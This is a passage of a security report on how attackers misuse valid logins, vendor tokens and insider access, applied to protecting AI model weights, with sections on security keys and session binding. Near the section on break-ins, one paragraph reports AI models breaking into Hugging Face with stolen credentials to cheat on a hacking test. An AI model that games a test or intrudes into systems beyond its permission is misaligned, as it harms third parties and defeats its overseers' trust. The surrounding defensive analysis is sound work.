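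An old account can be as useful to an attacker as an exposed key. In late November 2023, hackers whom Microsoft and the US government link to Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords against accounts at Microsoft. One password worked on an account that belonged to an old test system and had no second factor. A test application on that system still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's main corporate environment, and the hackers used it to grant themselves access to employees' mailboxes. They read the email of senior executives and of staff in the legal and security departments, including messages about the hackers themselves. Microsoft detected the intrusion in January 2024. The hackers later used secrets from the emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems.

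The hackers got into a low-value Microsoft system because its login required no second factor, then used an application's forgotten permissions to reach the email of the chief executive's colleagues. They didn't have to deceive any employee, so a company that had perfectly protected every current employee's login could lose its email in the same way.

### Tokens held by vendors

When a company connects an outside service to its data, it normally gives that service a token that lets it read the data at any time without a person logging in. A vendor with a thousand customers may hold a thousand of these tokens, so a single breach at the vendor can give an attacker access to all of those customers' systems.

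Salesloft's chat product, Drift, connected to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their sales and support cases. In 2025 an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account, then into the cloud environment that ran Drift, and stole the customers' tokens. For about ten days in August, the intruder used them to export data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies, including several security firms. Mandiant, which tracks the group as UNC6395, reports that it also used stolen tokens to download clients' code repositories and searched those for more keys.

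The customers' employees had not been tricked, and their second factors didn't matter because this kind of token works without one. The customers could still have limited the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records, accepting its token only from Drift's own network addresses, or keeping passwords out of their support cases. Verizon says that many of 2025's prominent cloud breaches involving third parties resulted from missing multifactor authentication, credentials nobody had replaced, or excessive permissions. In the vendors' cloud systems Verizon examined, fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

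Sometimes the attacker supplies the connected application. In the first half of 2025, a group that Mandiant calls UNC6040 telephoned employees and persuaded them to authorize a modified copy of a legitimate program. Each employee logged in on the real site and approved the connection. The attackers' program could then export the company's data under its own token.

### Where each identity was lost

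| Route | Case | Where identity was lost | Control missing or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relayed login | ShinyHunters calls, 2026 | Employee typed a password and code into a fake page | Second factor tied to the genuine site; a check before adding a new device |
| Saved passwords | Snowflake customers, 2024 | Infostealer on a user's computer | Multifactor authentication; replacing leaked passwords |
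| Session stolen by malware | CircleCI, 2022 | Engineer's laptop, after a proper login | Tokens that work only on the original device |
| Session in an uploaded file | Okta, 2023 | Okta's support system | Protection of a service account; limits on where a session works |
| Repeated prompts | Uber, 2022 | Contractor approved a login someone else had started | Second factor that a tap can't satisfy |
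| Help-desk reset | MGM Resorts, 2023 | Help desk, by most accounts | Identity checks during account recovery |
| Secrets in files | QUIETVAULT, 2025 | Developer's machine | Short-lived tokens; storage that other programs can't read |
| Forgotten account | Microsoft, 2023–24 | Old test account with a guessable password | Multifactor authentication; removal of unused permissions |
| Vendor's token | Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Vendor's cloud environment | Narrow permissions; limits on where a token works |

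Only two of these nine cases, the ShinyHunters calls and Uber, depended on an employee or contractor making a mistake while logging in. The Snowflake and Microsoft intruders did not need such a mistake because the accounts they entered had no second factor. In the other five cases, the intruders used stolen sessions, account recovery, or tokens held by programs and vendors, so a stronger login for employees would have done little to stop them.

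### Does this apply to an AI developer facing a state?

The percentages don't transfer well to theft of model weights. Verizon's sample consists of breaches that somebody noticed and recorded. Ransomware, which is hard to overlook, was involved in 48% of them, and state-affiliated groups in close to 15%. A spy who quietly copied a file would be much less likely to appear in the data, and Verizon acknowledges that it tends to miss classified breaches, among others. The figures also mostly reflect what works against the easiest targets, because a criminal who can't get into one company tries another. A state that wants one developer's weights will keep trying different routes into the same company.

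The methods carry over much better, because states already use them. The Microsoft intrusion began with a guessed password. Mandiant reports that UNC1549, a suspected Iranian group, used stolen credentials to log in to a virtual desktop that its target had set up for a supplier, and got into the target's network from there.

The attacks by UNC6201, Mandiant's name for a Chinese espionage group, are more worrying for a company with valuable files. The group planted a backdoor on network appliances that can't run ordinary security monitoring, and probably captured valid credentials as they passed through. It then used those credentials to log in to the servers that manage the company's virtual machines (computers that exist as files on a larger one). It copied whole virtual machines, including identity providers and stores of secrets, and searched the copies while they were switched off, so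 the search couldn't trigger alarms on the originals. Intrusions involving this backdoor went undiscovered for an average of 393 days. Mandiant associates the campaign with two software flaws, so someone counting intrusions by how they began might well classify it as an exploit, even though the attackers relied heavily on valid logins.

An AI developer may also be better defended than the average victim. If every account has a strong second factor, old passwords from an infostealer are nearly useless, and a state would have to rely more on live sessions, account recovery, vendors or recruitment. Verizon finds social engineering in about a quarter of espionage incidents, often after a long effort to build rapport. Some attackers run a fake hiring process and ask the candidate to fix code that contains malware. AI researchers get plenty of genuine job offers, so a fake one would seem plausible.

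The cases are least informative about the last stage of the theft, moving the weights out. Most of the intruders wanted emails, customer records or more credentials, which are small next to a frontier model. The Ticketmaster thieves advertised 1.3 terabytes of data, which is close to the size of Kimi K3's weights. If they were telling the truth, it is possible to move that much through a valid login. But they took the data from a data warehouse, which exists to let its users run large queries and export the results. There are far fewer legitimate reasons to send a terabyte out of a weight store, so its owner can block transfers that a data warehouse would have to allow.

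## What has happened at AI companies so far?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found the same a year earlier. The publicly known incidents are less serious. Some people leaked weights that a developer had already given them, and others ran a model they had no right to use. Intruders accessed parts of some customers' models at a hosting company. Several employees have faced lawsuits or criminal charges over company secrets other than weights. In most of these cases, someone started with a genuine login, job or copy of the model.

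### Leaks of weights that outsiders already held

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People download torrents from one another's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta has not publicly named the leaker, who was presumably an approved researcher or someone who had got the files from one.

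The Mistral leak also began with a legitimate copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Users noticed its answers resembled those of the French company Mistral's closed models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. Mensch said the copy had a hidden watermark and was quantized, meaning its numbers had been rounded to shrink the file.

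People with valid access leaked the weights of LLaMA and a Mistral model, but neither leak was a theft from the developer's own systems. Meta had chosen to distribute LLaMA widely, and the Mistral model was no longer the company's best. The files were also small by current standards. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, less than a tenth the size of the Kimi K3 download.

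Both companies learned of their leaks because the leakers published the files. If the customer's employee had quietly sold the Mistral model to one buyer, the leak might never have been discovered. A developer that hands out copies also loses control over how many people can read them, because each recipient decides which of its staff get access.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a group of outsiders used a closed frontier model without permission, though they apparently never held its weights. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their own software. The outsiders, a small group that gathered information about unreleased models on the chat service Discord, began using it the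 same day.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that person's access gave the group part of what it needed. The group also needed the model's web address, which it guessed. *Bloomberg* first reported the story on April 21, after the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

Later accounts, which draw on *Bloomberg*'s, differ about the basis for the guess. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes it to information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes it to the group's familiarity with the way Anthropic formats the addresses of its other models, and doesn't mention Mercor. Both could be true, since the group may have learned the format from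 the stolen information. The word "leaked" in the first headline is misleading, because the article describes people using the model and doesn't report that anyone copied its weights.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. Its wording suggests that it learned of the access from *Bloomberg*, two weeks after it began, though it may have noticed something earlier and not said so. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access.

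Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release, but the case is much less serious than a weight theft because Anthropic could end that access by closing an account or moving the model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made something like this nearly inevitable. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That is a guess. He may be right about use of the model, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone could have reached the weights.

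### Incomplete weights at Fireworks AI

The closest thing to a confirmed weight theft from a company's internal systems happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found an intruder using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the intruder used them to read the settings of customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

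Fireworks AI revised its earlier account on November 9, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights, as does 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*.

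It is unclear what "incomplete" means. The intruder might have opened only some of a model's files, or perhaps only the results of fine-tuning and not the underlying model. The reports don't name the customers whose models were involved or say whether the intruder copied the weights or only had access to them. Fireworks mainly sells access to open models, so much of what its customers keep there may be adapted from weights that anyone can download. The incident shows an intruder with valid credentials reaching weights that somebody meant to keep private, but it is not a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model.

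The attackers may not have been after the weights. Fireworks linked the October 6 intrusion to a criminal group that makes money by reselling stolen access to language models, which is known as LLMjacking. According to Google research cited by 林, one such method can generate up to $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Criminals in this business want computing that someone else pays for, and a stolen weight file does not give them that.

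*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports a second intrusion on October 24, in which attackers came in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and reached more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told the reporters in Claims Journal that this breach included tens of thousands of files. Some of Fireworks' customers have since reported breaches that they trace to the company. Uber, one of these customers, says that the intruder used the vendor's valid credentials and that its alerts never fired. Fireworks has not said how anyone got hold of its internal credentials.

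The November revision is a reason for caution about the other cases in this section, several of which rest on a company's early statement that it has found no evidence of anything worse. Fireworks presumably believed its first statement too, and took about a month to find out that the statement was wrong.

### Employees and trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole information about the chips and software behind the supercomputers Google uses to train its models. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarizes the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal Google cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded it to his own computer. By then he had founded an AI company in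 China.

The 2024 indictment explains why Google took about a year and a half to discover Ding's first uploads. Prosecutors said that Ding pasted the material into a notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which hid where the text had come from. They also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. In early December 2023, Google detected him uploading some other files. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google checked his older network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup.

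Ding's login, laptop, badge and job were genuine. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On August 20, a judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of espionage but upholding the trade-secret conviction (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Some coverage of the US sanctions announced in October, including China Money Network's, still describes him as convicted of espionage.

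xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made comparable allegations in a civil suit. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, claiming that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal device in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying about two weeks later in a review of security logs, and that Li then admitted taking files and trying to cover his tracks. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and xAI has not publicly said that Li took the weights of its model, Grok.

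The Software Engineering Institute found that many insiders steal within 30 days of leaving, which fits the allegations against Li. That pattern only partly fits Ding, who made his last download just before he resigned but had collected the documents over most of a year. A company that watched only departing employees would have missed nearly all of his theft.

### The recording device at OpenAI

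A criminal case from October 2026 concerns conversations rather than files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on September 30, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted.

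On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that Alfozan placed a recorder in a room he had no authority to enter or attend meetings in. According to the complaint, the room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere showed him near it on nearly a dozen occasions in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

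Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the complaint cites chatbot prompts about building such a device, and that the defense has asked the public to withhold judgment. OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the recorder and trace its origin.

OpenAI fired Alfozan. It told Tucker that "at this time" it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights", customer data or source code. The FBI was still investigating.

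It isn't publicly known whether Alfozan was acting for anyone else. Tucker notes that the complaint doesn't detail what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors raised his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family when they argued against bail. On October 19, a judge ordered him held as a flight risk.

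In late November a judge approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. On December 3, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that prosecutors had asked a judge to revoke the bond. His lawyer says he has complied with every condition.

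If the allegations are true, an employee's job got him into the building and close to the room, and weak control over one door let him enter it. No restriction on the weight store would have stopped him. Recordings of executives' conversations may be valuable in themselves, but they could also help someone plan a later theft, for example by revealing who has access to what.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face

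In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New York Times* made the breach public in July 2024, reporting that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI has not explained how the hacker got in, so outsiders don't know whether a stolen login was involved.

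In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for material to help them cheat on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI says the models combined previously unknown software flaws with stolen credentials, and that both companies' security teams noticed the activity. The intrusion exposed internal datasets and service credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models.

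### What can so few cases show?

| Case | What was valid | What was taken | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | A researcher's copy, presumably | Full weights | Leaker posted them |
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Not disclosed | Discussions of technology | Press report over a year later |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Job, login and badge | Over 2,000 pages on AI infrastructure | Google checked old logs after hearing of his startup |
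| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's copy | Rounded-off weights of an older model | Leaker posted them |
| Li at xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Job and work laptop | Confidential files | Review of security logs |
| Mythos, April 2026 | A contractor's access | Use of the model | Group showed a reporter |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Service credentials, once stolen | Internal datasets and credentials | Security teams noticed |
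| Alfozan at OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Job, but no right to enter the room | Recordings, if the device worked | Staff found the device |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Internal credentials | Secrets, datasets and access to incomplete weights | Fireworks noticed the misuse |

Individual cases show that an engineer can upload confidential documents for most of a year before his employer notices, and that strangers can use a contractor's access to reach a restricted model on the day it is announced. In the LLaMA, Mistral, Mythos and Fireworks cases, the access belonged to an outside researcher, a customer, a contractor or a hosting company, so better control over the developer's own staff would not have helped.

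Ding took documents, and xAI accuses Li of taking confidential files, but neither case involves a known theft of weights. Weights may well be harder to steal, since a terabyte of data can't be copied out through a notes app. They are also less useful to an engineer who is changing jobs or founding a company. He can use a design or a training method in his next job and pass it off as experience. A rival that started running Grok's weights would have trouble explaining where it got them, though a state that wanted the model for its own purposes would not.

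Instead of stealing weights, competitors can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. The agencies named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models affected. Distillation may work well enough to make a risky theft less attractive, though it doesn't produce an exact copy of the weights.

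How these cases came to light also limits what we can learn from them. Two leakers posted their files for anyone to download, the Mythos group gave a reporter a demonstration, and Ding pitched his startup at a public event. A spy would avoid such publicity, and a developer that noticed a theft might not announce it, just as OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 break-in.

The absence of a confirmed theft proves little about how often weights are stolen. Suppose five developers have each held weights worth stealing for four years without a confirmed theft. If each company had a 14% chance of a theft every year, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those twenty company-years (0.86^20). So the record is strong evidence only against annual rates above about 14%, and only if every theft becomes public. If one theft in five became public, an annual rate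 of 70% would give the same 5% chance of seeing none. The real rate is probably far lower than that, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from what we know about attackers and defenses, because too few incidents have been disclosed to estimate the rate from them.

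## What do hardware-bound keys stop?

A hardware-bound key stops an attacker who has learned an employee's password or can talk the employee into reading out a code. It works even if the employee notices nothing wrong. But it protects only the login, and an attacker can often get around it by waiting until the employee has logged in or by getting a new key added to the account.

### A login with a security key

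Most security keys follow FIDO2, the current version of the FIDO standard. The device that holds the secret is the authenticator, and it can be a USB key, a phone or a chip inside a laptop. For each site it creates two linked numbers. The private key signs messages and stays in the authenticator. The public key goes to the site, which can use it to check signatures but not to make them. One half of FIDO2, WebAuthn, covers the messages between the site and the browser, and the other half covers those between the browser and the authenticator. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, describe the exchange, which runs roughly like this:

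1. Enrolment. The employee asks to add a key, and the site sends some random data. The employee unlocks the authenticator with a PIN or fingerprint, and it creates a key pair for that site alone. It sends back the public key, which the site stores with the account. It can also send an attestation, a signed certificate showing what kind of device made the key.
2. Challenge. At the next login, the site sends fresh random data, called a challenge. Because the challenge is new each time, a recording of an old answer is useless.
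3. Signature. The browser passes the challenge to the authenticator, along with the name of the site it is connected to. The employee touches the key, and the authenticator signs with the private key it made for that name.
4. Check. The site verifies the signature against the stored public key. The signed data includes the address of the page that asked for it, so the site can also confirm that the request came from its own login page.

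The employee never has to judge whether the page is genuine, because the browser takes the site's name from its own encrypted connection and the authenticator has no key for an impostor's site.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a July 2025 guideline for US federal agencies, also recognizes a stricter method called channel binding, in which the signature covers details of the particular encrypted connection. The US government's smart cards use this method. An attacker who has obtained a certificate in the real site's name could defeat a check on the name alone, but not channel binding.

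### The 2022 attack on Cloudflare

On July 20, 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare received a text message within the same minute. The messages linked to cloudflare-okta.com, an address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. According to Cloudflare (2022), the page there looked identical to a genuine Okta login page. The fake page collected a username and password, sent them to the attackers over Telegram, and then asked for a one-time code.

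At a company that used such codes, the attackers could have relayed the password and code to the real login page, as the ShinyHunters callers later did. NIST doesn't count any typed code as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to the session the employee meant to open.

Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords. But the company requires a FIDO2 key for every application and doesn't use one-time codes, so the attackers got no further. Its logs show login attempts with the correct password that failed at the key requirement.

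The attackers' page apparently didn't try to relay a key's challenge, and it would have failed if it had. If the page had forwarded a real challenge from Okta, the employee's browser would have looked for a key registered to cloudflare-okta.com and found none. If the page had asked for the real site's key instead, the browser would have rejected the request because the domain names didn't match. Even an employee who was fooled and willing to touch the key would have given the attackers nothing they could use.

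Anyone who got past the page's code prompt would also have downloaded a program that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation. If the program had run, the keys would have helped much less.

### How good is the evidence?

Apparently the same attackers breached Twilio, a communications company, at about the same time. The comparison is useful but not an experiment, because the companies differed in other ways and Cloudflare's security team had confirmed within minutes that its network was blocking the fake site. The logs are better evidence, because they show that the attackers had working passwords and that the key requirement stopped them. Cloudflare also says it has seen no successful phishing since it introduced the keys, but in the same account it credits other products too, some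 of which it sells.

A Google spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of the company's more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. That is about 127,000 employee-years without a known takeover. If Google detected every takeover, the true rate was very probably below one per 40,000 employees a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of fifty people with access to weights would lose an account to phishing is about 0.1% a year.

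There are three reasons not to rely on that number. Google didn't publish the takeover rate from before 2017, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the keys. The spokesperson also referred to "reported or confirmed" takeovers, and a takeover by a careful spy might be neither. Finally, the average Google employee is a less attractive target than someone who can read a frontier model's weights.

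Newer research is mostly about how attackers could get around the keys, not how often they do. In 2026, Berladskyy and Aßmuth built two attacks, reviewed others, and concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". Since the 2018 figure, the case for keys has therefore rested more on their design than on field data. That seems reasonable for relayed logins, where we can follow exactly why the attack fails, but it is less reassuring for attacks the keys were never designed to stop.

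### Hardware keys and synced passkeys

A passkey is a FIDO2 key pair that a user can log in with instead of a password. At first every passkey stayed on one device, and a user who lost the device could lose the account. In 2019 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, officially recommended registering several authenticators per account. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web authentication, reports this recommendation but says the approach wasn't viable for the general public. Apple, Google and others now offer synced passkeys, which a cloud service copies between a user's devices.

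Syncing weakens the protection because the private key must be able to leave the device. In *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, Büttner and Gruschka (2025) judge it nearly impossible to extract a key from secure hardware, but they warn that malware could take a synced key from a computer's memory. Anyone who breaks into the user's account with the syncing service may also get the keys, they warn, and some services require only a master password to log in. Many services also let users share passkeys, and the owner can't be sure of getting a shared key back. An employer would have to worry that former employees had kept copies.

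In August 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 demonstrated attacks on synced passkeys in Google Password Manager, using Chrome on Windows. All start with malware on the victim's computer. In the mildest attack, according to Malwarebytes' *Google’s synchronized passkeys can be stolen in ‘Pass‑ta‑key’ attacks* (2026), the malware silently obtains a valid login without a fingerprint or PIN. In the worst, it extracts the master key that protects all the user's synced passkeys, and the attacker can keep using them after losing access to the computer. The passkeys still resisted fake websites.

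People who can reach weights should therefore use keys fixed in hardware. NIST's highest assurance level requires them and excludes synced passkeys. Cost and the risk of losing the key, the usual objections, matter much less to an AI company than to the public. Büttner and Gruschka put the price of a security key at $30 to over $100. At $100 per key, buying two for each of the 100 people whom RAND would allow to run code on the weights would cost $20,000. An employee who loses one key can then use the other instead of going through account recovery. At enrolment, the company can check the attestation and refuse any key that didn't come from an approved device.

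### Ways around the key

Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate possible attacks by how hard they would be to carry out. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the private key | Malware or physical access, depending on where the key is | Practically impossible |
| Intercept messages between browser and authenticator | Malware, and the user present | Hard |
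| Replace the user's new key with the attacker's during enrolment | Malware | Hard |
| Imitate the real site with a certificate the browser trusts | Malware or physical access, to install the certificate | Medium to hard |
| Relay a login that uses a phone over Bluetooth | A phishing page, and a device within Bluetooth range | Medium |
| Log in with a phished password and enrol a new key | An account that accepts a password alone | Easy |
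| Persuade the user that passkeys aren't working, and ask for the password | An account that still accepts passwords | Easy |

The attacks in the last two rows need only a phishing page, although Berladskyy and Aßmuth write that every attack they considered requires either a compromised system or physical proximity. These attacks are easy because they avoid the key. An account with a security key is only as safe as the weakest login method it still accepts, and many services keep the password as a fallback for users who lose their key. The attack on Cloudflare failed partly because Cloudflare had no such fallback.

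An attacker who enrols a key of their own can also keep access after the employee changes their password. The ShinyHunters callers did much the same when they registered their own devices after a relayed login. A help desk that resets the second factor for a convincing caller lets an attacker enrol a device without a phishing page. A company can defend against both by requiring an existing key before it adds another, and by replacing lost keys in person. That would be a nuisance for a retailer with thousands of shops, but it is quite practical for a few dozen people with access to weights.

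A key also doesn't help when an employee approves an attacker's request on the real site. In the device-code attacks described earlier, the employee enters the attacker's code on the genuine login page. The site's name is correct, so the key signs as usual, and the service gives a session to the attacker's device. Authorizing a malicious application works similarly. A company can configure its identity provider to block device-code logins for sensitive accounts and allow only approved applications, but the key itself provides neither protection.

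Malware on the employee's machine is harder to stop. In one attack that Berladskyy and Aßmuth review, malware starts a login at the real service in a hidden browser. It shows the employee a lookalike page that asks them to touch their key, and uses the resulting signature to complete the hidden login. Most security keys have no screen, so the employee can't see which login the touch will approve. NIST's highest assurance level requires a deliberate action, such as a button press, which at least prevents malware from using the key without the employee. But the attacker can often wait for the employee to log in and then use the session.

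### Binding the session to the device

The intruders at CircleCI and at Okta's customers used stolen session tokens, so a security key would not have stopped them. In a browser, a session token is usually a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a proposed web standard that makes a copied cookie expire quickly. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), who work on DBSC at Google, argue in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies, whatever the operating system. Under DBSC, the browser creates a new key pair in the laptop's security chip when the session begins and gives the site the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies, and each time one expires, the browser must sign a challenge with the private key to get another. A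 thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

The site's operator sets how long a cookie lasts. With a ten-minute cookie and a one-gigabit connection, a thief could download about 75 gigabytes, or roughly 5% of Kimi K3's weights, if the server stopped the transfer when the cookie expired. But ten minutes is long enough to enrol a new key if the site allows that without a further check. RAND's SL2 rule, which calls for a fresh touch of the hardware key before sensitive actions, would close most of this gap.

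Researchers often reach a computing cluster through command-line tools, which use access tokens instead of browser cookies. A related standard, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), binds these tokens to a key. The program signs a short statement with each request, and the service accepts the token only with a signature from the matching key. FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) presents both methods as additions to a FIDO login. DPoP doesn't require the key to be in hardware, so if the program keeps it in an ordinary file, malware can copy both the key and the token.

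An earlier scheme, Token Binding, linked tokens to a key that the browser used on its encrypted connections, but most major browser vendors withdrew support, according to the FIDO Alliance. DBSC is meant to be easier to adopt, since a site can add it without rewriting the rest of its login system.

### How far has session binding spread?

Google accounts are the largest deployment of DBSC. In May 2026, Google turned it on by default for personal and business accounts in Chrome on Windows, with no setting to disable it, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

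It is still rare elsewhere. TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) reported in August that Chrome supported it for only some users on Windows and macOS, and that each website had to add support. It wasn't clear whether other browsers built on the same code would follow.

Report URI, a web security service, began offering DBSC at every login on September 1. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device, according to *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026). Helme, who founded Report URI, believes it is one of the first sites outside Google to use DBSC in production. He notes that most of its users are security professionals and developers, so other sites may see a lower share.

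An AI company is better placed than most websites to use hardware-bound keys, because it can choose its employees' browsers and laptops. Getting support from the identity provider, the VPN and the cloud platform is harder, since other companies usually run them. Okta, an identity provider, took part in Google's trials.

There is little public data on how much theft DBSC prevents. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for the sessions DBSC protects, but they give no figure and don't describe how they measured the reduction.

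### Where session binding stops

DBSC forces a thief to work from the victim's device, but it doesn't remove a thief who is already there. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges that any program running as the user can probably still get signatures from the chip. The intruder at CircleCI used the stolen token from another location, which binding would have blocked once the cookie expired. But the malware was already on the engineer's laptop, and a more capable version could have sent its requests from there. W3C argues that binding still helps defenders, because malware that has to act locally is easier to detect. CircleCI's antivirus software missed the malware, so an AI company shouldn't count on detecting it.

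The binding also gives no protection if malware is present when the session begins, because the malware can register its own key, which the attacker can move to any machine. W3C says that DBSC gives a site no guarantee about the state of the device, so a company needs separate device checks.

Single sign-on, in which one login at the identity provider opens the other systems, makes this problem worse. Each of those systems may start its own session without prompting the researcher. W3C describes how malware with brief access to the researcher's laptop could imitate that step, starting a new session and binding it to a key that the attacker controls. The proposed fix is for every system to require the same key that the identity provider registered. Ackerman and colleagues listed this fix as still in development in April 2026. Until it is available, a company could have a well-protected session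 at the identity provider and weaker ones at the systems closer to the weights.

Protection can also disappear without anyone noticing. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* says that the browser falls back to an ordinary session on a device without secure key storage. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults at Report URI that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. Fallback makes sense for a public website that doesn't want to lock out a third of its users. A system that leads to model weights should reject unbound sessions instead, and somebody should test that it does.

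### A key proves who is present, not what they intend

At best, a security key proves that its owner is present and has approved a login. It doesn't show why the owner is logging in, so hardware-bound keys don't stop an authorized insider. Linwei Ding, for example, could have approved every login with a security key and still uploaded Google's documents.

They do hinder insiders who want to lend or sell their access. An employee can text a password to a buyer in another country, but has to physically hand over a hardware key and its PIN. Ding's colleague could scan his badge for him while he was in China, but a key that needs a fingerprint is harder to lend. An employee could get around this by enrolling a second key for an accomplice or by letting the accomplice control the laptop remotely, so the company still has to control enrolment and remote-access software. Keys also make it harder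 for an employee to blame suspicious activity on a stolen password. They don't stop an insider who is willing to copy the weights in person, because that insider can log in as usual.

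## What do zero trust and device checks add?

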